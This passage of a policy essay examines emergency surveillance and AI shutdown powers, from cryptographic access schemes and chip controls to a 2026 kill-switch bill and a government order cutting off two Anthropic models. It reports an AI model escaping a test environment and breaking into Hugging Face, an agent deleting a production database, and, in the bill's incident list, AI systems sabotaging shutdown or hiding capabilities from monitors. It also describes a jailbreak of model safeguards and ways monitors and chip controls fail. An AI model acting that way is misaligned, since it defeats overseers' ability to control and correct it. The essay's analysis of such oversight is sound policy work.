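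Whether the design could expand in an emergency depends on the policy its builders fixed at the start. A cap of 10,000 targets would stop the police from monitoring ten million people, but if the policy made an exception for emergencies, anyone able to declare one could remove the cap. The public would at least find out about an expansion immediately, as the bank depositors in Henan did when their health codes turned red. But so would the attackers, and Green and colleagues note that determined criminals can encrypt their messages separately before sending them. Protesters who didn't do this would be easier to monitor than terrorists who did.

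### Finding only the people in several data sets

Some investigations can search everyone's records without exposing most of them. In 2010, robbers struck banks in three cities in Arizona and Colorado, and a witness saw some of them using a phone. The FBI obtained lists of the roughly 150,000 phones that had connected to towers near the banks around the times of the robberies. One phone appeared on all three lists, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers, but the FBI had also collected the records of nearly 150,000 other people.

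In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) designed a search that would have revealed only the matching phone. It uses two kinds of encryption. One makes the same phone number look different each time it is encrypted, so nobody can spot repeats, while the other makes it look the same every time. Several agencies each hold their own keys.

At the start, every agency has locked the lists with its key of the first kind. Each agency in turn removes its own lock and adds a temporary one of the second kind, while the other agencies' locks keep the numbers hidden throughout. When the last agency has finished, identical phone numbers have identical encrypted forms, so the agencies can see which entries appear on all three lists. They then unlock only those. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key.

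In the later tests reported in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016), processing 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes, down from nearly two hours. The paper also extends the method to suspects' contacts. If each person has 30 contacts, following three links from one suspect leads to up to 27,000 people, most of them innocent. The method keeps the list of these people encrypted until the agencies compare it with another list.

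Speed would probably not be an obstacle in an emergency. Searching 300 million records would take about two weeks at the tested rate, but more machines could shorten that. The search is also useful on a small scale, so a government could practice with it on ordinary crimes. But investigators need several places or times to compare, as they would have after a series of bank robberies. They might not have these before the first release of a germ.

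The veto also makes the search less reliable. If the search needs three agencies and each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, it fails 27 percent of the time. Removing the veto would fix this, but it would also remove the main defense against misuse, because the search can just as easily list everyone who attended three opposition meetings. The search protects bystanders, but it would still expose the organizers of those meetings.

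### Public proofs about secret orders

Courts often keep surveillance orders secret so that suspects don't find out. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) proposes a way for the public to check such orders without reading them. It starts from a complaint by Stephen Smith, an American judge, that courts forget about orders they have sealed, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, affecting more than 57,000 accounts.

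A judge who signs an order would post a "commitment" to it on a public ledger. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that nobody can open early or refill later. The police would do the same for their request to a company, and the company for its response. They would then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a proof could show that the police asked for no more than the order allowed. Courts could also jointly calculate totals, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing any single case.

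This design would hold up better in an emergency than the others because it doesn't block anything, so it causes no delay. But it only makes misuse easier to discover afterward. It might also reveal very little once the system was in full use, because the public would have almost nothing to check if a single order covered the whole population instead of thousands of orders covering individual suspects.

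The proofs also depend on accurate log entries. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can guarantee that a log matches real events. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on someone she was romantically interested in. The proposed system would probably have exposed the forgeries, because no judge would have posted matching commitments, but it could not expose an agency that switched on a camera and posted nothing.

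### The case against built-in access

Security engineers have argued about systems like these since April 1993, when the US government announced the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed the chip for encrypted telephones after learning that AT&T was about to sell such a phone. The government split each chip's unique key into two parts and placed one in escrow with the standards agency NIST and the other with a division of the Treasury Department.

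At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their parts of the chip's key, and decrypt the call. This was threshold authorization that required both holders, but both were executive-branch agencies that answered to the same president.

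In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that Clipper users could fake the block of data that gave police access, so that their calls stayed encrypted but the police could not decrypt them. Nobody found a flaw that exposed users' calls. According to Monteiro, Clipper failed mainly for commercial reasons. Companies expected foreign customers to reject a product that gave access to the US government but not to their own. Encryption software was also becoming almost free, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

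*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) restated the engineers' technical objections to the chip when the FBI again asked for access. Many modern messaging apps discard each key soon after using it, so someone who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. Built-in access means keeping something that can unlock old messages. It also creates a store of keys that will tempt dishonest employees and attract intruders like those in the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases, and it makes software more complicated, which leaves more room for mistakes.

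Technical safeguards can contain subtle mistakes. In 2018 the software executive Ray Ozzie promoted a system in which police who had seized a phone would send a code from its screen to the manufacturer and receive an unlocking code. The cryptographer Eran Tromer quickly found an attack. A criminal steals a victim's phone, builds a fake phone that displays the victim's code, and lets the police seize the fake. When the police type the unlocking code into the fake, it sends the code to the criminal, who can then unlock the stolen phone.

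Defenders of access reply that refusing it also does harm. Preneel quotes Rod Rosenstein, then US deputy attorney general, who argued in 2017 that "warrant-proof" encryption puts privacy above public safety. Kleppmann (2021) argues in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* that police who can't get lawful access use hacking tools instead, and that nothing about those tools shows whether the police used them lawfully. He would prefer an explicit access mechanism that holds the police to account and rules out undetectable mass surveillance.

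Some leading critics of built-in access had already accepted regulated police hacking as the lesser evil, because software will always have flaws. Monteiro answers that if a hacking tool leaks, it endangers everyone who uses the software it targets. This happened in 2017, when attackers used a leaked NSA tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

Another reply is that manufacturers already guard the very valuable keys they use to sign software updates. The cryptographer Matthew Green objects that a company may need an update key only once a month, whereas police requests would arrive every day, so more employees would need access. This objection is weaker for a standby capacity, because its keys could stay in a vault for years. But a system that runs at a low level to stay in working order would need its keys more often and lose part of this advantage.

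Monteiro's main argument is that better engineering would not settle the matter, because everyone, including people whom nobody suspects of anything, would still have to live with a mechanism for reading their messages. A sufficiently secure design would answer the objection that criminals might break in. A new law that allowed phone searches only for grave crimes might also answer it, since this would reduce the total risk. I think Monteiro's objection is the more important one to a standby capacity, because a president could activate it with genuine keys for a false emergency without breaking the system's security.

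### AI monitors that forget

Cryptography can compare phone numbers, but it can't easily tell whether a man in a kitchen is making soup or explosives. In early 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed that a capable AI model could act as a trusted go-between in cases too complex for cryptography. The model would run in a closed environment with strict limits on its output, and would keep no memory of what it had seen. Used for surveillance, it might work like this:

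1. A camera encrypts its footage so that only a sealed computer can read it.
2. An AI model on that computer checks the footage against a published list of violations.
3. If it finds none, it sends nothing. If it finds one, it reports only the place and the type of violation.
4. The computer erases the footage and everything the model derived from it.
5. The computer's chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, so that outsiders can check that nobody replaced it.

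This is close to an electronic bomb-sniffing dog. It could cover a whole population without officers watching anyone's home, so it suits the emergency better than crumple zones or individual warrants. But at the earlier detector's error rate, it would still report about 8 million innocent people worldwide.

Erasing the footage makes errors harder to correct. If the monitor falsely reports someone, he can't use the footage to prove his innocence, and auditors can't check it to count the plots the monitor missed. Keeping the footage behind each report would help the accused. Testers could measure how often the monitor misses plots by staging fake ones in front of the cameras.

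A monitor that runs all the time is no longer dormant, even if it reports very little. Only its ability to detect violations not yet on its list remains on standby. A government could activate the system fully by adding violations to the list, and could misuse it by adding "organizing a strike". Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them. The design used a form of threshold secret sharing, so that Apple could see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could force Apple to search for other images, and the company abandoned the plan.

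The signed statement in the last step also has a weakness. In October 2025, American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from its supposedly sealed area with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack worked on fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases it yielded the keys that sign such statements. Engineers may fix this flaw, but the holders of a surveillance system usually keep its computers in their own buildings, so they have the physical access that such attacks require.

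### Who can change the rules

All of these designs assume that someone trustworthy controls the machines and their software. Before the FBI paid to unlock that iPhone, it asked a court to make Apple write a new version of the phone's software, without the feature that could erase the data after too many wrong passcodes. Apple would also have had to sign the new version so that the phone accepted it. Whoever controlled the updates could change the protections around the encryption, so the FBI didn't need to break the encryption itself.

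Apple fought that order in court, but companies don't always win, and they may have to fight in secret. After Apple introduced stronger encryption for online backups, the British government ordered it to disable the protection, according to Monteiro. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and challenged the order. The government tried and failed to keep the challenge secret.

Builders could make the software permanent to prevent changes, but then nobody could repair a flaw like the one in Clipper, and the system might have to stay secure for decades. They could instead require five of seven key holders to approve each update, much as Buterin would require joint consent to keep AI hardware running. But a ruler who can replace the chips could bypass the key holders, or might force them to approve an update by threatening their families.

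Safeguards can still force a usurper to spend time and involve more people. At the 10 percent monthly chance of exposure used earlier, a one-month plot has a 90 percent chance of staying secret. If replacing chips and rewriting software stretched the plot to six months, that chance would fall to 53 percent. The added risk of exposure helps only against people who need secrecy. A government with a loyal army can announce the new rules on television, order the manufacturer to install them and arrest any key-holder who refuses.

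## What standby powers to halt AI have been proposed?

The most concrete proposals for a standby capacity concern AI. Companies train the most advanced models on many thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Inspectors can therefore count the chips and officials can cut the power, which would be impossible with the glass and metal in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. A government that misused such a system could do great economic damage, but monitoring chips doesn't require cameras in people's homes, so it would learn much less about its opponents than it would from freedom tags.

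Halting a finished model is harder if copies have spread. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, who considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." But Vermeer calls a worldwide cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do". The problem is greatest with models that anyone can download, because the company that made them can't switch off other people's copies.

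### The off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development or deployment on demand. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction by default. Under the proposal, governments would agree on which AI activities to prohibit, track AI chips, check what people use them for and decide how to handle violations.

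MIRI's *Summary* also proposes that governments restrict the publication of better training methods and steer key researchers toward safer work. Chip controls alone would become less effective as training methods improved. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold each year, about 400 chips would be enough after five years, and inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies as well. Restricting research could keep chip monitoring narrow, but it would mean censoring scientists.

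MIRI thinks the infrastructure for halting AI could take years to build, so it wants governments to start before they agree on whether to use it. This applies Bostrom's argument about building time to AI, and people who disagree about the danger could still support keeping the option open. Once the infrastructure exists, a disaster that people recognized as a warning might lead to a short pause and later to a long moratorium. Specialized AI, such as AI for medicine, could continue during the moratorium. Governments might also act without a warning, since none may come.

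MIRI expects little dispute over giving people the means to stop a technology that might cause a catastrophe. But people who fear a self-coup have a reason to object to this power even while it is unused, because a future president would inherit it.

Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, argued in Canada's parliament for building an off switch for AI. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Bourgon said that building it "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development". It would let governments strictly limit the most powerful general systems if they had the political will, which Bourgon said they certainly lacked. Bourgon also said MIRI had recently released a model international agreement, partly to list what an off switch would need.

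MIRI released that draft in November 2025. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared, monitored facility. A hidden group of exactly 16 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The draft's limits would apply as soon as the agreement took effect rather than being held in reserve, but a standby system would need the same chip registers and inspectors.

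MIRI's judgment of the risk of misuse varies. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rated the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as "mid" for the off switch. It gave the same rating to a world with little regulation and a "high" rating to an American race for dominance. The later summary describes the risk as "relatively low" if the international community builds the switch together, and more severe if one country already has a decisive lead. Both judgments depend on control staying shared. Even then, the United States and China could agree to exempt their own military projects while enforcing the limits on everyone else.

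### Controls inside the chips

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a server at a known place, using a key that only the chip holds. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and couldn't appear to be in a data center near that server.

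Expiring operating licenses could stop a chip from running, whereas location checks can only find it. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discuss such licenses in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A secure part of the chip would let it run only while it held a valid license, which an authority would have to renew. The three authors note that many devices, such as phones that refuse unapproved software, already contain much of the necessary technology.

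An authority could then halt a chip by not renewing its license, but it would have to wait for the current license to run out. With a 90-day license, a dangerous project could continue for up to 90 days. Mark Nitzberg, who runs a research center on AI safety at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip should have to receive a message every minute to keep it running. A network fault of a few minutes could then stop a data center whose operator had done nothing wrong.

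Licenses for individual chips also let an authority choose its targets. This is useful against smugglers, but a government could equally refuse to renew the licenses of a company that served an opposition party.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Buterin also proposed a pause that nobody could aim at a particular target. He preferred to start with rules that make people liable for harm from AI, and would turn to hardware only if something stronger proved necessary. The hardware would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, which would give people time to prepare. One version would work as follows:

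1. Manufacturers put a secure module in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in home computers.
2. Each week, three international bodies sign a message that allows the hardware to keep running. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. Each module checks for all three signatures and stops its hardware if one is missing.

The three signatures don't name any device, so the bodies can't keep one data center running without releasing signatures that every other data center can use too. A president who wanted to cut off an opponent's AI would have to give up his own. To stop the bodies from secretly passing signatures to their friends, Buterin suggests that the modules could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can easily alter.

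This protection covers only hardware that contains a working module. A government could keep older chips, manufacture some without the module or break into the modules in its own buildings. If it then called a pause, it would have most of the computing power still running. A country that relied less on AI would also lose less from a pause, so it could call one to harm rivals without breaking any rule.

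The system needs all three signatures to keep running, so any one body can stop it alone. This reverses the usual effect of threshold authorization, in which requiring more keys makes misuse harder. If each body had an independent 5 percent chance of coming under the control of someone who would use a shutdown for blackmail, there would be about a 14 percent chance of this happening to at least one of them.

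If each of the three bodies independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would also be about 14 percent. Signing four weeks in advance would prevent most of these accidents, but a real pause might then take four weeks to begin. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce both risks, but a pause would then need the support of two bodies.

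### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such controls would create single points of failure, help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in chips it sold in China.

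Reber's security argument applies most clearly to a chip that obeys a remote shutdown command, because an attacker could forge the command. Expiring licenses avoid this risk, but an attacker could still block the renewals. Location checks are much less dangerous. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had itself built optional location software for customers.

As introduced in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips for export and a study of further mechanisms, but not remote shutdown. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, therefore overstates the original text when it describes the bill as a kill switch for chips. According to the article, the bill was gaining support for inclusion in the 2026 defense bill. On December 3, 2026, lawmakers were still weighing stricter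 chip controls for the defense bill and seeking President Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the federal government order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Their draft of July 13 covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud computing prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. But the secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions every year, and could therefore extend the law to smaller companies without another vote in Congress.

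Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, shut it down and cut off users. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Outside of testing, any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
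- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the rule about unintended behavior requires actual harm. AI agents often do things that nobody intended. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login credentials problem. A secretary who wanted a pretext could probably find one in such cases.

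The trigger is narrow in its timing. The secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning of a disaster wouldn't be enough. A minor incident might come first and justify an order in time, but that isn't guaranteed.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' press release, presents the bill as a response to two recent events, but the draft might not have covered either. In the first, which OpenAI disclosed in July, one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill exempts testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could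 argue that the test ended when the model escaped, since the draft defines red-teaming, a search for a system's weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment, but the model would still be unreleased. The second event was the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline. The government had judged their safeguards too weak, but weak safeguards are not among the incidents the bill lists.

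#### Who decides, and who can object

The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The president appoints all four officials and can dismiss them, so they would provide little protection against a president who wanted a false emergency.

An order has to be proportionate to the incident. It may include shutting down the whole system or targeting accounts that the secretary identifies as likely to cause another incident, break the law or violate the company's terms of service. Buterin's rule, by contrast, is all-or-nothing. Suspending one criminal's account does far less damage than turning off a model that millions of people use, but a secretary could use a real incident as an excuse to cut off an opposition party's accounts.

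Review would come mostly after an order had done its damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the draft gives users no right to appeal.

The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order. Congress wouldn't have to vote, whereas Ackerman's plan would require larger and larger majorities to continue an emergency. Nonpublic information from the companies would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might be unable to check whether an incident had happened.

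Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The higher fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. But the attorney general could also sue, and few companies would want to defy a court.

#### Status in late 2026

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control the House and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post there.

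The Senate's version is a bill from John Kennedy. In September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on it or on two other AI bills. That week a single Republican's objection blocked an attempt to fast-track a kill switch bill, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The title refers to the fact that no national switch can stop AI in other countries.

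### The arguments over the bill

Lieu's main argument resembles Bostrom's case for building a system calmly. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. In June the government had to improvise with a trade law, which gave it no option between inaction and a shutdown. Lieu promises that under the bill officials would restrict a model first and shut it down only if milder measures weren't enough. The draft would require an order to be proportionate, but it wouldn't require officials to try those measures first.

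Lieu also compares the power to recalls of unsafe food, toys and cars. The comparison is a good argument for clear legal authority, but shutting down a popular model could disrupt thousands of businesses within minutes, whereas a toy recall rarely interrupts anyone's work.

According to the sponsors' press release, 86 percent of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. Voters can want companies to have that ability without wanting one cabinet member to decide when to use it.

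In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) criticize kill switch proposals for leaving it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's draft names the person who decides but is much vaguer about what counts as an unintended goal. Shutting off the right thing could also be difficult when many companies have built the same model into their own products.

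The CyberScoop article calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor and compares it to the Clipper chip. The analogy is imperfect, as the article concedes, because Clipper put private messages at risk, while a kill switch could make services unavailable. Losing those services could still be very serious once banks, power grids and water systems depend on AI agents.

But a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, so an attacker who controlled those servers wouldn't need a new mechanism. The draft also wouldn't let the government shut a model down remotely. Officials would have to order the company to do it, and its staff could refuse an unlawful order, at the risk of a large fine. A fast, well-rehearsed shutdown procedure would still be an attractive target, and companies would have to guard it better than Vodafone Greece guarded its unused wiretapping software.

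CyberScoop's article also warns that foreign governments won't want to depend on AI that Washington can turn off. The June order gave them reason for concern even without the bill, though a permanent legal power might strengthen it. The article considers revenue and computing costs poor measures of danger. They are easy to check, but a cheap model could still be very good at hacking. The article instead recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These would make incidents less likely, but they wouldn't stop a model that was already out of control.

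*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, begins with an imaginary AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks the power grid. The group argues that a kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. A software switch could fail in such a case. Cutting the power would still work if the AI ran only in buildings the company knew about, but not if it had copied itself elsewhere. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also doubts that a kill switch will work in the long run, according to The News International.

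The draft partly addresses the concern about infrastructure. The secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting it when writing the rules, and consider measures such as moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital or power company could make such a move quickly only if it had practiced, which supports the writers' own call for more testing and resilience.

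Vermeer gives a different reason to doubt that switches controlled by companies would be enough. Shutting down a system costs money and helps competitors, so a company has little incentive to do it even when it easily could. This favors giving someone outside the company the power to order a shutdown, though not necessarily one official who answers to the president.

### Calls for the ability to slow down

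Some people in the AI industry want governments to be able to slow development before an incident. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the letter in arguing for regulation. As with MIRI's off switch, governments would build the tools before deciding whether to use them, so the signers didn't have to agree on when to slow down.

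Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call, according to Hall. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

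The power to block training would come closest to a standby capacity, because officials could leave it unused until a test revealed a danger. The waiting period would be part of normal development and would give evaluators time to find a problem. It would help only if the government could act on their findings before the wait ended.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Capture here means that companies shape regulation for their own benefit, not that they take control of a standby system. Established companies could afford tests and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could, and they might influence what the tests measure. But the waiting period would hurt whichever company was ahead the most, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Lawmakers could also exempt newcomers with a revenue threshold like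 the $500 million in Lieu and Moran's bill, although a small company with a dangerous model would then be exempt too.

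## What happened when the US government had two AI models cut off in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, without waiting for any of these proposals to become law, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It relied on existing export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30.

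Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's order to a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

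| Date and Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that his researchers have found a way around Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and demand that it take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives |
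| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### How much warning did Anthropic get?

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the 1 p.m. call gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details of the threat. But an administration official said officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Neither side has published a record of the calls, so it is unclear whether they had any serious discussion before 1 p.m.

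The 90-minute deadline applied to the demand made by phone, and Anthropic did not meet it. The written order came almost three hours after that deadline and took effect immediately. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that messaged Fable about once a minute. Fable answered at 9:57 p.m. but was unavailable at 9:59. Anthropic therefore complied about four and a half hours after the written order and about nine hours after the call.

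The government took little more than a day from Amazon's warning to activate this capacity, compared with weeks for the NSA's bulk collection in 2001. The Commerce Department needed no equipment or forces of its own because Anthropic, whose staff obeyed, controlled access to the models. Amazon's cloud division cut off "all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to LBC. The same letter would have achieved much less against a downloadable model, or a company willing to risk the criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened.

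### A letter designed for chip exports

Export-control law requires companies to get a license before sending certain items abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department usually sets license requirements in published rules, but it can also impose one privately on a single company through an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

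Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a regulation that applies when an item might serve the military intelligence of China, Russia or several other listed countries. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

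Lutnick could act without first publishing a finding or holding a hearing. The regulation lets officials notify a company individually, and the 2018 act (text on govinfo) exempts most export-control decisions from the general federal rules on public notice, hearings and court review. This makes sense for a crate of chips, which an exporter could ship during a hearing. Anthropic could apply for a license afterward, but officials start by presuming they will refuse, according to the regulation published by BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls.

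Even other departments had little say. In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer is harder to reconcile with the letter's second legal ground, the section on emerging technologies, which directs the president to run an interagency process to identify such technologies (reproduced by FindLaw).

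### Did the law cover it?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible. He thinks export controls most clearly cover a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The government could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use this way, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

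It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

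Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that users run. That is also laborious but possible, yet the deemed-export rule does not control the version that users run.

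The letter's scope seems even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation names a few countries, while the letter applied to foreigners everywhere, so even a Canadian programmer needed a license. Just Security calls this breadth unprecedented, although the type of letter was not new. Officials in a hurry seem to have stretched a power they already had, as with the NSA's phone records program.

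### Was it about security?

The government's main stated reason was the method that Amazon's researchers had found. According to Anthropic, the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

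Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this result, but it had some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. The tests show that the reported answers weren't unique to Fable, but they can't rule out that a variation on the method would have unlocked something worse. The government has not published an evaluation that would show whether it had evidence of this.

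Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Fortune (2026) also cites a report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

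These worries fit a rule about foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's discovery does. They would also help explain Kessler's testimony that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. They are a reason to restrict Mythos and check its users, but they don't explain why every foreigner was banned from using Fable.

People suspected another motive because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export order. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's earlier measures illegal and baseless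 (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), while a narrower case was still pending. That ruling did not concern the export order, which came from a different department.

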